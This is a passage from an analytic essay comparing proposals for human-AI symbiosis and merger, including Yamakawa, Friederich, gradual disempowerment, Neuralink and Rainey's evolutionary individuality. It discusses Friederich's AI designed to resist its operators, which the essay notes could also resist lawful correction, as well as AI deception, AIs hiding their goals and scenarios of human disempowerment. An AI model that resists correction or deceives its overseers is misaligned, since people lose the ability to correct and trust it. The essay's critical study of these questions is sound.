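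Yamakawa also considers how people could threaten the superintelligence, either by developing a switch that sets off electromagnetic pulses around the world to disable electronics or by pretending to have several ways of shutting it down. He warns that either might destroy trust. His second premise strengthens the usual objection to threats, that they give the stronger side a reason to remove whoever makes them. A bluff would also have to fool a superintelligence that, under his first premise, humans cannot control.

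A version for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence later that year, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), counts the well-being of AI as a goal alongside that of humans. In June 2025 Yamakawa announced the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, which calls for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. At a meeting in Tokyo the following month, he proposed four ways of getting there, which *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarizes:

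- Guide AIs to develop ethical systems of their own that are favorable to humanity.
- Build an "immune system" in which AIs monitor and control rogue AIs.
- Agree on an international framework for humans and AIs to defend themselves together.
- Form decentralized human groups that AIs trust, which would share in governing as leadership passed from humans to AIs.

Asked at the meeting what humans could offer AIs, Yamakawa answered that living societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could use them as a reference. The benefit is real but may be brief, because a machine may need to study a reference only once. His 2024 proposal mentions that the program AlphaGo learned from human games of Go. A year after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, a new version that had learned without any human games beat AlphaGo.

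Another speaker, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, was more optimistic because of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Programs now play it far better than people, yet professionals study with them, and the young champion Sota Fujii has made the game more popular than ever. The example shows that people can keep enjoying and paying for human skill after machines surpass it, but shogi programs do not compete with people for food or energy.

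The main objection to Yamakawa's plan is that it only postpones the alignment problem. If nobody can control a superintelligence, humans will be safe only if it chooses to treat them well, and getting it to make that choice is the alignment problem. Supporters can reply that the plan does not assume humans and machines will be equals, and is meant for intermediate outcomes, where an AI is neither fully aligned nor completely indifferent. Small improvements could matter a great deal in such cases.

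Both are partly right. The plan gives up on obedience, which is one kind of alignment, but it still depends on some degree of care. The immune system, for example, works only if most of the AIs in it are already on humanity's side. The plan's most promising measures are attempts to produce that care. So the scenario is a mutualism if the first measure succeeds. If it fails, Yamakawa's premises point toward something worse, and decentralized communities or settlements in space would at best help some people survive it.

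Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, also aim for symbiosis, but their proposal begins while people are still in control. They argue that a superintelligence would have no good reason to follow conventional human values, so humans and AI should shape their values together. People would oversee the AI from outside, use automated tools to find where its values differ from theirs, and make the final decisions. Developers would also give the AI a sense of self and then empathy, starting early, much as one teaches a child. Like Hinton, Zeng and colleagues start from the bond between mothers and offspring, which they regard as the origin of human morality.

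They give duties to both sides. Humans would have to respect AI's privacy, for instance, and AI would have to protect human existence. They acknowledge that harmony would not be guaranteed and that a failure by either side would bring down the whole arrangement. They want oversight as well as empathy, because an AI that understands people well can use that understanding to deceive them.

The proposal is weakest in its idea that human values should change too. Values change, often for the better, but if people came to value whatever suited the machines, that would be Winner's reverse adaptation, and the two sides' agreement would not show whether people were well off. It would help to ask whether the machines had changed any of their own goals for the sake of humans. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how to tell a value both sides shaped from one the stronger side imposed.

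### An AI that does not simply obey

The philosopher Simon Friederich, who wrote with Boudry on whether AI evolves, worries about machines that do what they are told. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (Friederich, 2023), he uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, for an AI that always tries to do what its operators want. Such an AI would give its operators enormous power, which they could use to win wars or to set up a dictatorship with surveillance so good that no opposition could form. A dictator might later hand so much authority to the AI that people lost control of it after all.

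Friederich distinguishes between risks from a transition and risks from a lasting state of affairs. The danger of building an AI with the wrong goals is mostly a transition risk, since it passes once developers know how to avoid it. The danger that someone will abuse an obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63%. Good leaders might keep the yearly chance low for a while, but others would eventually replace them.

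He argues that laws about who may use the AI would not be enough, because a leader who broke them would still have the AI's help, much like a leader whose police obeyed him even when he broke the law. He proposes instead an AI that no operator could take over. He compares it to a constitutional court and to universities, whose academic freedom helps them resist powerful people who want particular conclusions. The AI would respect human rights and serve human welfare, but it would also have some preferences of its own. It might want people to live in large cities or to make a certain kind of art. People would freely go along with these preferences in return for what the AI did for them.

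This would be a mutualism if the AI's preferences were as mild as those examples. Its terms would depend on how developers had designed the AI, and no single person could change them. But an AI that can resist a dictator can probably also resist a parliament. If its developers had given it a mistaken idea of human rights, the features that protected it from seizure would also make the mistake hard to correct. Friederich would need an AI that could tell a lawful correction from an attempted coup, and the two can look alike when people disagree about who is lawfully in charge.

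He may not have really given up alignment. He acknowledges that people who use the word more broadly might call his AI aligned, since it would serve humanity in general. In that sense he has changed who the AI is aligned with, and developers would still have to make it care about the right things. He grants that "do what your operators want" is a clearer target, but suggests that an AI would have less reason to hide what it wanted if developers did not demand perfect obedience.

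Other countries complicate the plan. Democracies that shared the AI with dictatorships would have to weaken its commitment to rights, but if they refused to share it, the dictatorships would build their own. Friederich tentatively proposed that democracies develop the AI first, grow rich with it, and admit other countries if they became more democratic. He recognized that hurrying would make it more likely that someone built an AI with disastrous goals. When he later shared the article online, he wrote that he now thought development might have to slow radically for the transition to turn out well. This change makes the proposal more consistent, because an institution meant to serve many generations is hard to design in a race, but it also makes the proposal depend on international cooperation, which the first version had tried to do without.

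### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how humans could lose power without any AI trying to take over, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because these systems could not work without them. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that harmed its members too badly died out with them. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason to serve them weakens, and people find it harder to use the powers they formally keep.

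Suppose a school costs a government 10 per child and raises each child's later taxes by 15. A government that cared only about revenue would build it. Once machines do most of the work, the same school might raise later taxes by only 2, and that government would raise more revenue by spending the money on a data center. This can happen even if nobody in the government dislikes children. Voters can still insist on the school, but it now has to compete with every other use of the money.

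A later paper with the same short title, *Position* (2026), compares this to states that live on oil. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. That timing usefully corrects Moravec, who assumed that voters could still impose a tax after their work had become worthless. The paper goes too far in claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have given citizens a good deal of money but very little power, so these countries illustrate the loss of influence better than the loss of income.

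*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, suggests that before people compete with independent AIs, they are likely to compete with people who use AI. If those who let an AI make their choices get more done, they may outcompete those who do not, and a growing share of important work will then reflect values that nobody fully holds.

One critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their power but doubts that everyone would. When wages vanish, income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. If alignment succeeded, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The reply therefore considers it about a tenth as likely that all humans lose power despite solved alignment as that power becomes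 extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

That argument depends heavily on whether machines can own things. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, so that their wealth grows by 10% a year. Human wealth grows by 7%, because people spend part of the return. The machines' share would be about 14% after a century and 72% after two. If machines could own nothing, their share would stay at zero. Property rights might protect machines from exploitation by humans, but over a long period they could also leave machines with most of the wealth.

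Toward its end, the same reply gives a stronger version of the scenario, in which about 20 AI companies compete and people who hand over more decisions get ahead of those who hold back. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they already do, and come to prefer AIs that play down the danger. Those who still want to hear the truth invest less in AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. The reply's author found this version more convincing than expected.

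The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of a singularity could itself cause an upheaval before one arrived, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail.

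He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But opposition needs leverage, and workers whose labor nobody needs cannot accomplish much by striking. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the losses are small and fewer people see a reason to resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes nearly the opposite view, that people can wait and respond as the problem develops. Waiting would be sensible if people could be sure of keeping the power to respond.

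*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. People could keep every formal right and still meet both conditions. One way to check would be to look for recent cases in which ordinary citizens reversed a decision that an AI system made and the system's owners wanted to keep. If such cases became rarer while complaints did not, people would have reason to think that their rights no longer worked.

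Gradual disempowerment may not be parasitism, because parasitism requires someone who gains as well as someone who loses. People would lose, and the gains could go to a small group of owners or to AIs with goals of their own. But institutions could also keep growing without benefiting any person or AI. That would resemble what biologists call amensalism, a relationship that harms one party and leaves the other unaffected, as when cattle trample grass on their way to water. People might find this harder to deal with than a parasite, because they would have no one to bargain with.

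### The scenarios compared

In the table, S marks an answer the author stipulates, and A marks one the author argues for, whether or not the argument succeeds. "Open" means the author leaves the question mostly unanswered.

| Scenario | Who are the parties? | What is good for them? | Compared with what? | Could either side leave? | What holds the terms? | Will they last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
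| Moravec: retirement on robot wealth | Citizens and robot companies (S) | Comfort for humans, enjoyment of service for robots (S) | Life with work (A) | Companies can move; people who become robots must leave Earth (A) | Votes and built-in laws (A) | On Earth, with growing danger from space (A) |
| Hinton: AI as mother | Humanity and AI (S) | Human survival (S) | Replacement by an AI that does not care (A) | Open | The AI's care (A) | Yes, because carers want to go on caring (A) |
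| Banks: the Culture | People and Minds (S) | Freedom and pleasure for people, company for Minds (S) | Open | Yes (S) | Kindness and the disapproval of other Minds (S) | For thousands of years (S) |
| Lovelock: machines that need the Earth | Living things and cyborgs (S) | Survival (S) | An overheated planet (A) | Open | Shared need for a cool planet (A) | For a time (A) |
| Yamakawa: symbiosis without control | Humanity and a superintelligence that wants to survive (A) | Survival and present human values; later, AI's well-being too (S) | Facing a superintelligence unprepared (A) | Perhaps some people, by settling in space (A) | Machine ethics, monitoring by AIs and joint defense (A) | Open |
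| Zeng and colleagues: co-alignment | Humanity and AI with claims of its own (S) | Whatever both sides come to value (S) | AI that humans align from one side only (A) | Open | Oversight and empathy (A) | No guarantee (A) |
| Friederich: AI as a social project | Citizens of democracies and an independent AI (S) | Welfare and rights for people, mild preferences for the AI (S) | An AI that obeys its operators (A) | People cooperate freely (S) | A design that resists takeover (A) | Across generations (S) |
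| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | People and the institutions that stop needing them (A) | Human influence (S) | Institutions that still need people (A) | Increasingly hard for people (A) | Very little once the need has gone (A) | No (A) |

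## Judging scenarios in which humans and machines merge

In most of those scenarios, people depend on the restraint of machines that are separate from them. Some futurists propose merging humans and machines into one being. The machines' intelligence would then belong to people too, and nobody would have to bargain with it or hope that it was kind.

### Kurzweil, Musk and brain implants

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has made this case for decades. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* outlines his division of the universe's history into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to the conquest of the universe. Humans merge with their technology in the fifth. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect the outer layer of the brain to computers elsewhere. He expects this to make human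 intelligence millions of times greater by 2045.

Kurzweil thinks people would survive merging with machines because the change would be gradual. A body replaces much of its material over the years without the person dying, and he thinks a mind could exchange neurons for electronics in the same way. He also accepts that the electronic part would come to do nearly all the thinking. If the two parts started out equal, and the electronic part doubled in capacity every year while the brain stayed the same, the brain would supply about 0.1% of the total capacity after ten years and about a millionth after twenty.

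Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain implants. Taylor, in *After The Human*, quotes its aim as "symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Musk argues that a person with a phone is already a kind of cyborg, limited by how slowly thumbs can type. He has said that without a faster link, people could become something like house cats to a far more intelligent AI.

Current implants do much less than this. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralyzed below the shoulders. In January 2024 surgeons implanted a device with 1,024 electrodes in his brain, and he learned to move a cursor by intending to move his hand. Many of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, so engineers changed the software to make better use of the rest. Neuralink later reported that he had reached 8 bits per second, where a choice between two equally likely targets conveys one bit. The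 company's own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. In early 2026 the company said that 21 people had joined its trials. Other research teams have turned paralyzed people's attempts to speak into text. These devices restore lost abilities, and none is known to have made a healthy person think better.

Even a much faster link might help less than Musk hopes. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or solving puzzles. If that is right, a perfect connection would send a person's decisions to the machine instantly, but the person would still take as long to make them.

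Mark C. Taylor, a professor of religion, argues for merger from his own experience. He has type 1 diabetes and depends on an AI-operated device worn on his belt. He thinks treatment inevitably turns into enhancement, and that people and technologies already cannot exist apart. His device is good evidence that a close and permanent link can benefit someone. But the device has only one function, and he can check whether it is working by measuring his blood sugar. A device that helped him decide what to want would be much harder to check. Taylor also asks why anyone should align a superintelligence with human values when those values are destroying the Earth, so he is not really aiming to protect people as they are.

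### How inherited devices could create a new individual

Merger would not have to involve surgery. In his 2023 paper, Paul Rainey describes how people and ordinary devices could become a single unit of natural selection, as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. For natural selection to act on pairs of people and devices, the pairs would need offspring that resemble them. Rainey argues that a law or custom could bring this about in a few steps:

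1. Devices affect how many children their owners have, for example by influencing whom they meet and how they look after their health. Phones already do this to some extent.
2. Each device learns from its owner, so the devices come to differ.
3. When people have a child, they copy the algorithms from a parent's device onto a new device for the child.
4. Each person and device now form a pair that resembles a parental pair. The kinds of pair that leave more children become more common.
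5. Selection favors pairs whose members work well together, and people come to depend on their devices. Eventually the partnership might continue without the law.

At the start, only the device is fully dependent, because it cannot be copied without its owner, while the owner could manage without it.

Rainey illustrates the fourth step with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green cells in 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every two days they discarded the 30 wells that were furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, they still had yellow communities. When they chose the 30 wells at random instead, the green cells took over because they grew faster. Selecting whole communities therefore kept the red cells from dying out. Rainey expects that the two kinds of cell would eventually come to need each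 other, though the experiment does not show this. He bases this on mathematical models of similar communities, which evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable even after outside selection stops.

His paper calls such a transition between humans and AI "imminently realizable". This claim is more plausible for the copying than for the evolution that is supposed to follow. If people with one kind of algorithm had 2.2 children on average and everyone else had 2, that algorithm would need about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half. Companies update software every few weeks, and one update could erase most of the differences that parents had passed on, so the device would spread more like an infection than like an inherited partner.

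Selection would also favor whatever increased the number of children, even if it made people's lives worse. For example, an algorithm could spread by making contraception harder to find. Rainey worries more that a government or religious group could deliberately alter what passes to children for the group's own goals. That group, rather than the human or the machine, would then benefit most.

One objection is that people have always evolved alongside their tools, and nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer are one individual. Rainey replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond at once. The biologist Daniel McShea also objects, giving four reasons to doubt that human societies have become higher-level individuals or soon will. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that they put his article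 last in the journal issue, which also includes Rainey's, to emphasize how speculative the field still is.

### Tools that become parts

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg described a merger on a larger scale in their *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* In the opening, reprinted in Bownds (2025), they imagine one AI system spread through the world's institutions that advises people, mediates between them and modifies its own code. The system would not reproduce, but competition would favor it for its ability to coordinate people and to persist.

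*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a division of labor in which the AI would be the informational hub and humans would provide reproduction and energy. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. They want people to study past evolutionary transitions so that humans can steer this one and keep their agency, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

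Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organization. But the whole can become more stable without its parts becoming safer. A human body, for example, is more stable than a loose cluster of cells partly because it kills billions of its own cells every day.

AI also differs from the partners in earlier mergers because humans made it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself. Most things a lineage produces, such as tools and language, never become part of a new individual. A few become independent of it, such as the facial tumors of Tasmanian devils, which began as one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil as a parasite with its own line of descent. Rainey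 thinks a product could instead become part of its maker's system of inheritance, and that people might not notice this happening to AI because they are used to thinking of it as a tool.

He considers three ways it might happen. A lasting AI could change which people do well without being copied itself, like the system he imagined with Hochberg. AIs that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with humans. Or parents could pass AI to their children, as in his earlier paper. Only the second and third would let the combination of human and AI reproduce.

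Combinations of people and AI might begin to evolve by natural selection in companies sooner than in families. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that resemble them. If an AI held all of a firm's routines, training and decision rules, the owners could copy it to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run much the same firm. If they did this every year, market competition could select among such firms far faster than selection could act among families. Rainey expects such firms to choose and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. The firm would need those people as a group but could replace any one of them.

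According to Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey does not predict that any of this will happen, but he warns that having created AI would not protect humans. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner became the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and humans could end up in the role of the other partner, which became the mitochondrion.

### When a pair would be one mind

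A unit of natural selection doesn't need a mind, as any oak tree shows. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else a human and an AI would need in order to think as one. He describes five levels of integration:

- The person uses AI for particular tasks and could stop without changing their habits.
- AI organizes information for the person, who still sets the goals and judges the results.
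- The two develop lasting routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's.
- Shared records make what they do next depend on their history together.
- They maintain a joint memory of events, which both can revise and which guides many kinds of thought.

Shi considers the first two common and the third emerging. He thinks that the fourth is possible in some AI agents and that nobody has established the fifth.

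Suppose a man has quarreled with his brother, and his AI assistant keeps a record of the quarrel. On Shi's account, the man and the assistant would be one mind only if his recollections changed the record and the record changed how he later remembered the quarrel. The shared memory would also have to affect his plans and feelings, and last for months. A driver who depends on a navigation app does not meet this standard, even if she is lost without it.

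Researchers could test for most of this, which makes Shi's account more useful than a vague claim that people are already cyborgs. But Shi also requires the joint memory to fit the human's goals and leave the human in control of corrections. This requirement is odd in a definition of one mind, because a human and a machine could presumably form one mind with the machine in charge. It works better as a condition for a merger to be good for the human.

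Shi also warns that harm can occur well before the fifth level. If the assistant wrongly recorded that the brother started the quarrel, the man might avoid him for years and come to think of himself as the injured one.

### The mutualism test after a merger

If humans and machines have become one, either as the kind of mind Shi describes or as the aggregate individual that Hu-Bolz and Stovold consider, they may no longer have separate benefits to compare. The difficulty starts before they merge, because, as Sørensen and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to work out what each partner gains and loses once they can no longer live apart.

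Mitochondria are the best-studied case. Their bacterial ancestor had genes for thousands of proteins. According to *Single-Cell Genomics Reveals the Divergent Mitochondrial Genomes of Retaria (Foraminifera and Radiolaria)*, fewer than a hundred of those genes remained in the mitochondrion of the last common ancestor of all complex cells. The rest had disappeared or moved to the nucleus. *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* reports that human mitochondria now carry genes for just 13 proteins. Genes in the nucleus encode about a thousand other mitochondrial proteins, which the cell makes outside the mitochondrion and then imports.

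Mitochondria are among the most successful bacterial descendants by number of copies. But they cannot live outside the cell, which makes most of their parts and destroys mitochondria that work badly. Someone who counts copies will call this mutualism, though it may look like capture if the test is who has control. Comparing them with free-living mitochondria would help, but none exist.

Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis*, question the assumption that partnerships in which one organism lives inside another are mutualistic. They discuss them as power struggles, which are closer to exploitation than to mutual benefit. A later book chapter, also titled *Endosymbiosis* (2022), draws on their work to argue that even for mitochondria, the costs and benefits depend on one's point of reference. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, add that even after a very long time together,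 each partner still evolves in ways that often harm the other, and the one inside can become trapped.

The comparison with humans has limits. Nothing feels good or bad to a mitochondrion, so losing genes harms it only in a technical sense. But the comparison is still a useful warning that a part can be essential to a successful whole and have almost no control over what the whole does.

For a merged being, asking what has happened to each part makes more sense than asking which part benefits. An observer can look at whether the rest of the being controls a part, whether that part has lost abilities, and whether something else could replace it.

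Control shows most clearly in disagreements. If the human part wants to stop working and the machine part wants to continue, someone could record which part gets its way. Disagreements about facts are less informative, because a sensible person often gives way to a machine that knows more. It would be more worrying if the machine part also won most disagreements about goals. An outsider may have more control than either part, since a company that can change an implant's software can change which part wins.

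Some abilities can be lost without harm. Few people mind having forgotten how to do long division. The loss is more serious if the human part can no longer remember its own past without the machine, form a plan, or notice that the machine has made a mistake.

Replacement is the hardest of these to judge. Some microbes that live without oxygen have mitochondria with no genes left, and *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondrion altogether. In a merged human, gradual replacement might be either survival or a slow death. Kurzweil's patient survives if memories and character are what make someone the same person, but if consciousness depends on living tissue, the patient may disappear while the electronics still produce reports that all is well.

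The table applies these tests to mergers that already exist or that writers have proposed.

| Merger | Which part decides? | What does the human part lose? | Could the whole do without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that controls a diabetic's insulin | The patient, within limits | Very little | No |
| Implant that moves a cursor | The patient | Very little, apart from the risks of surgery | No |
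| Kurzweil's extended brain | Unclear, since electronics do most of the thinking | Nearly all of its share of the thinking | Probably |
| Rainey's inherited device | The person at first, later unclear | The ability to manage without the device | Not while humans do the reproducing |
| Rainey and Hochberg's global AI | Mostly the AI | Much of its autonomy | Any one person, but not everyone |
| A company whose AI the owners copy | Mostly the AI, under the owners | Influence over how the firm works | Any one employee |

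The same tests apply to the machine part. A company might take a capable AI, remove every ability that doesn't serve one customer, and keep it attached to that customer until deleting it at the next upgrade. If the AI had interests, the human would be the host that had captured it.

### Whether merging would protect people

Musk has a better argument for merger than the slowness of typing with thumbs. The human brain already contains a more intelligent part that serves a less intelligent one. The cortex does most of the planning, while older structures below it, known as the limbic system, supply much of the hunger, fear and affection that the planning serves. People seem happy to have both. Musk suggests that AI could be a third layer, far more intelligent than the other two but still working for them.

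This is an example of ability serving desires that come from elsewhere. But the layers of a brain evolved together, and an ancestor whose cortex ignored hunger would have left few descendants. An AI layer from a company did not evolve with the brain, and it spreads when people buy it, whatever happens to their children. Rainey's inherited devices would come closer to what Musk needs, because a device would be copied only if its owner had children.

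Even a shared reproductive fate might not be enough to prevent exploitation, because the weaker partner can lose more as the whole does better. The alga *Chlorella* passes from one *Paramecium* to its offspring and divides in step with its host. Yet *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* found that stronger light made the partnership better for the host and more harmful to the algae.

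It is also unclear what the human part would contribute if the machine part were far more capable. One precedent is a form of chess that Garry Kasparov introduced in 1998, in which a human and a computer play as a team. For some years such teams could beat the best computers. As programs improved, the human's advice became less useful, and today it is more likely to weaken the computer's play than to improve it. Licklider's prediction that human–computer partnership would be temporary has come true in chess.

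People might still contribute goals, as the limbic system does. Goals need little thinking time, and a brain runs on only about 20 watts, so maintaining the human part could take few resources. But a merged being would have to compete with machines that have no human part. If it has to wait one second for its human part to approve each major decision, while a rival machine decides in a thousandth of a second, the rival can act up to a thousand times for each decision the merged being makes. The merged being could keep up by asking for approval less often, but eventually the human part might approve only general aims that the machine part had helped to write.

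Merger therefore moves the alignment problem inside the person. The machine part must still care about what the human part wants, or be kept from ignoring it. An AI that met this condition could also serve people without merging with them, and they could then switch it off more easily.

Leaving a merger can be painful even with today's devices. In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. It restored her confidence, and she later said that she and the device had become one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to keep the implant but had to have it removed, and she grieved for it. The implant seems to have done her a great deal of good, but the company's finances determined how long she could remain the person she had become with it.

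Consent is also harder to rely on after a merger. A person could leave instructions beforehand, such as to disconnect her if she stopped caring about her children. Suppose she did stop caring, and then refused to let anyone disconnect her. Her earlier self and her merged self would disagree, and it is not obvious whose wishes should count. She would probably refuse whether her values had matured or her machine part had taken over. People could reduce this risk by merging in small steps and disconnecting for a while after each one to decide whether to go on. Even then, a wish to reconnect might only be a symptom of withdrawal.

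In Rainey's scheme, children would receive a device before they could agree to it. Parents make other lasting choices for their children, such as which language they speak, but a language doesn't send data to a company, and the child can learn another one.

People who did not merge would face the same problem with merged humans as they would have faced with machines. They would probably have some advantage, because merged humans would have unmerged parents and friends and so might start out caring more about ordinary people than a machine built from scratch would. But Vinge's reviewer feared that amplified humans would form a sinister elite, and there is little historical evidence that shared ancestry prevents exploitation.

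Many people might also merge without wanting to. A surgeon who didn't want an implant might find that hospitals hired only surgeons who had one. She could accept one freely and still be worse off than if nobody had them, just as students seemed to be worse off than if nobody used TikTok. A law could forbid employers and schools to demand implants, and require banks and governments to keep serving people without them. People without implants could pass that law fairly easily while they were still most of the voters, but they would find it much harder to enforce against merged people who could outthink the inspectors.
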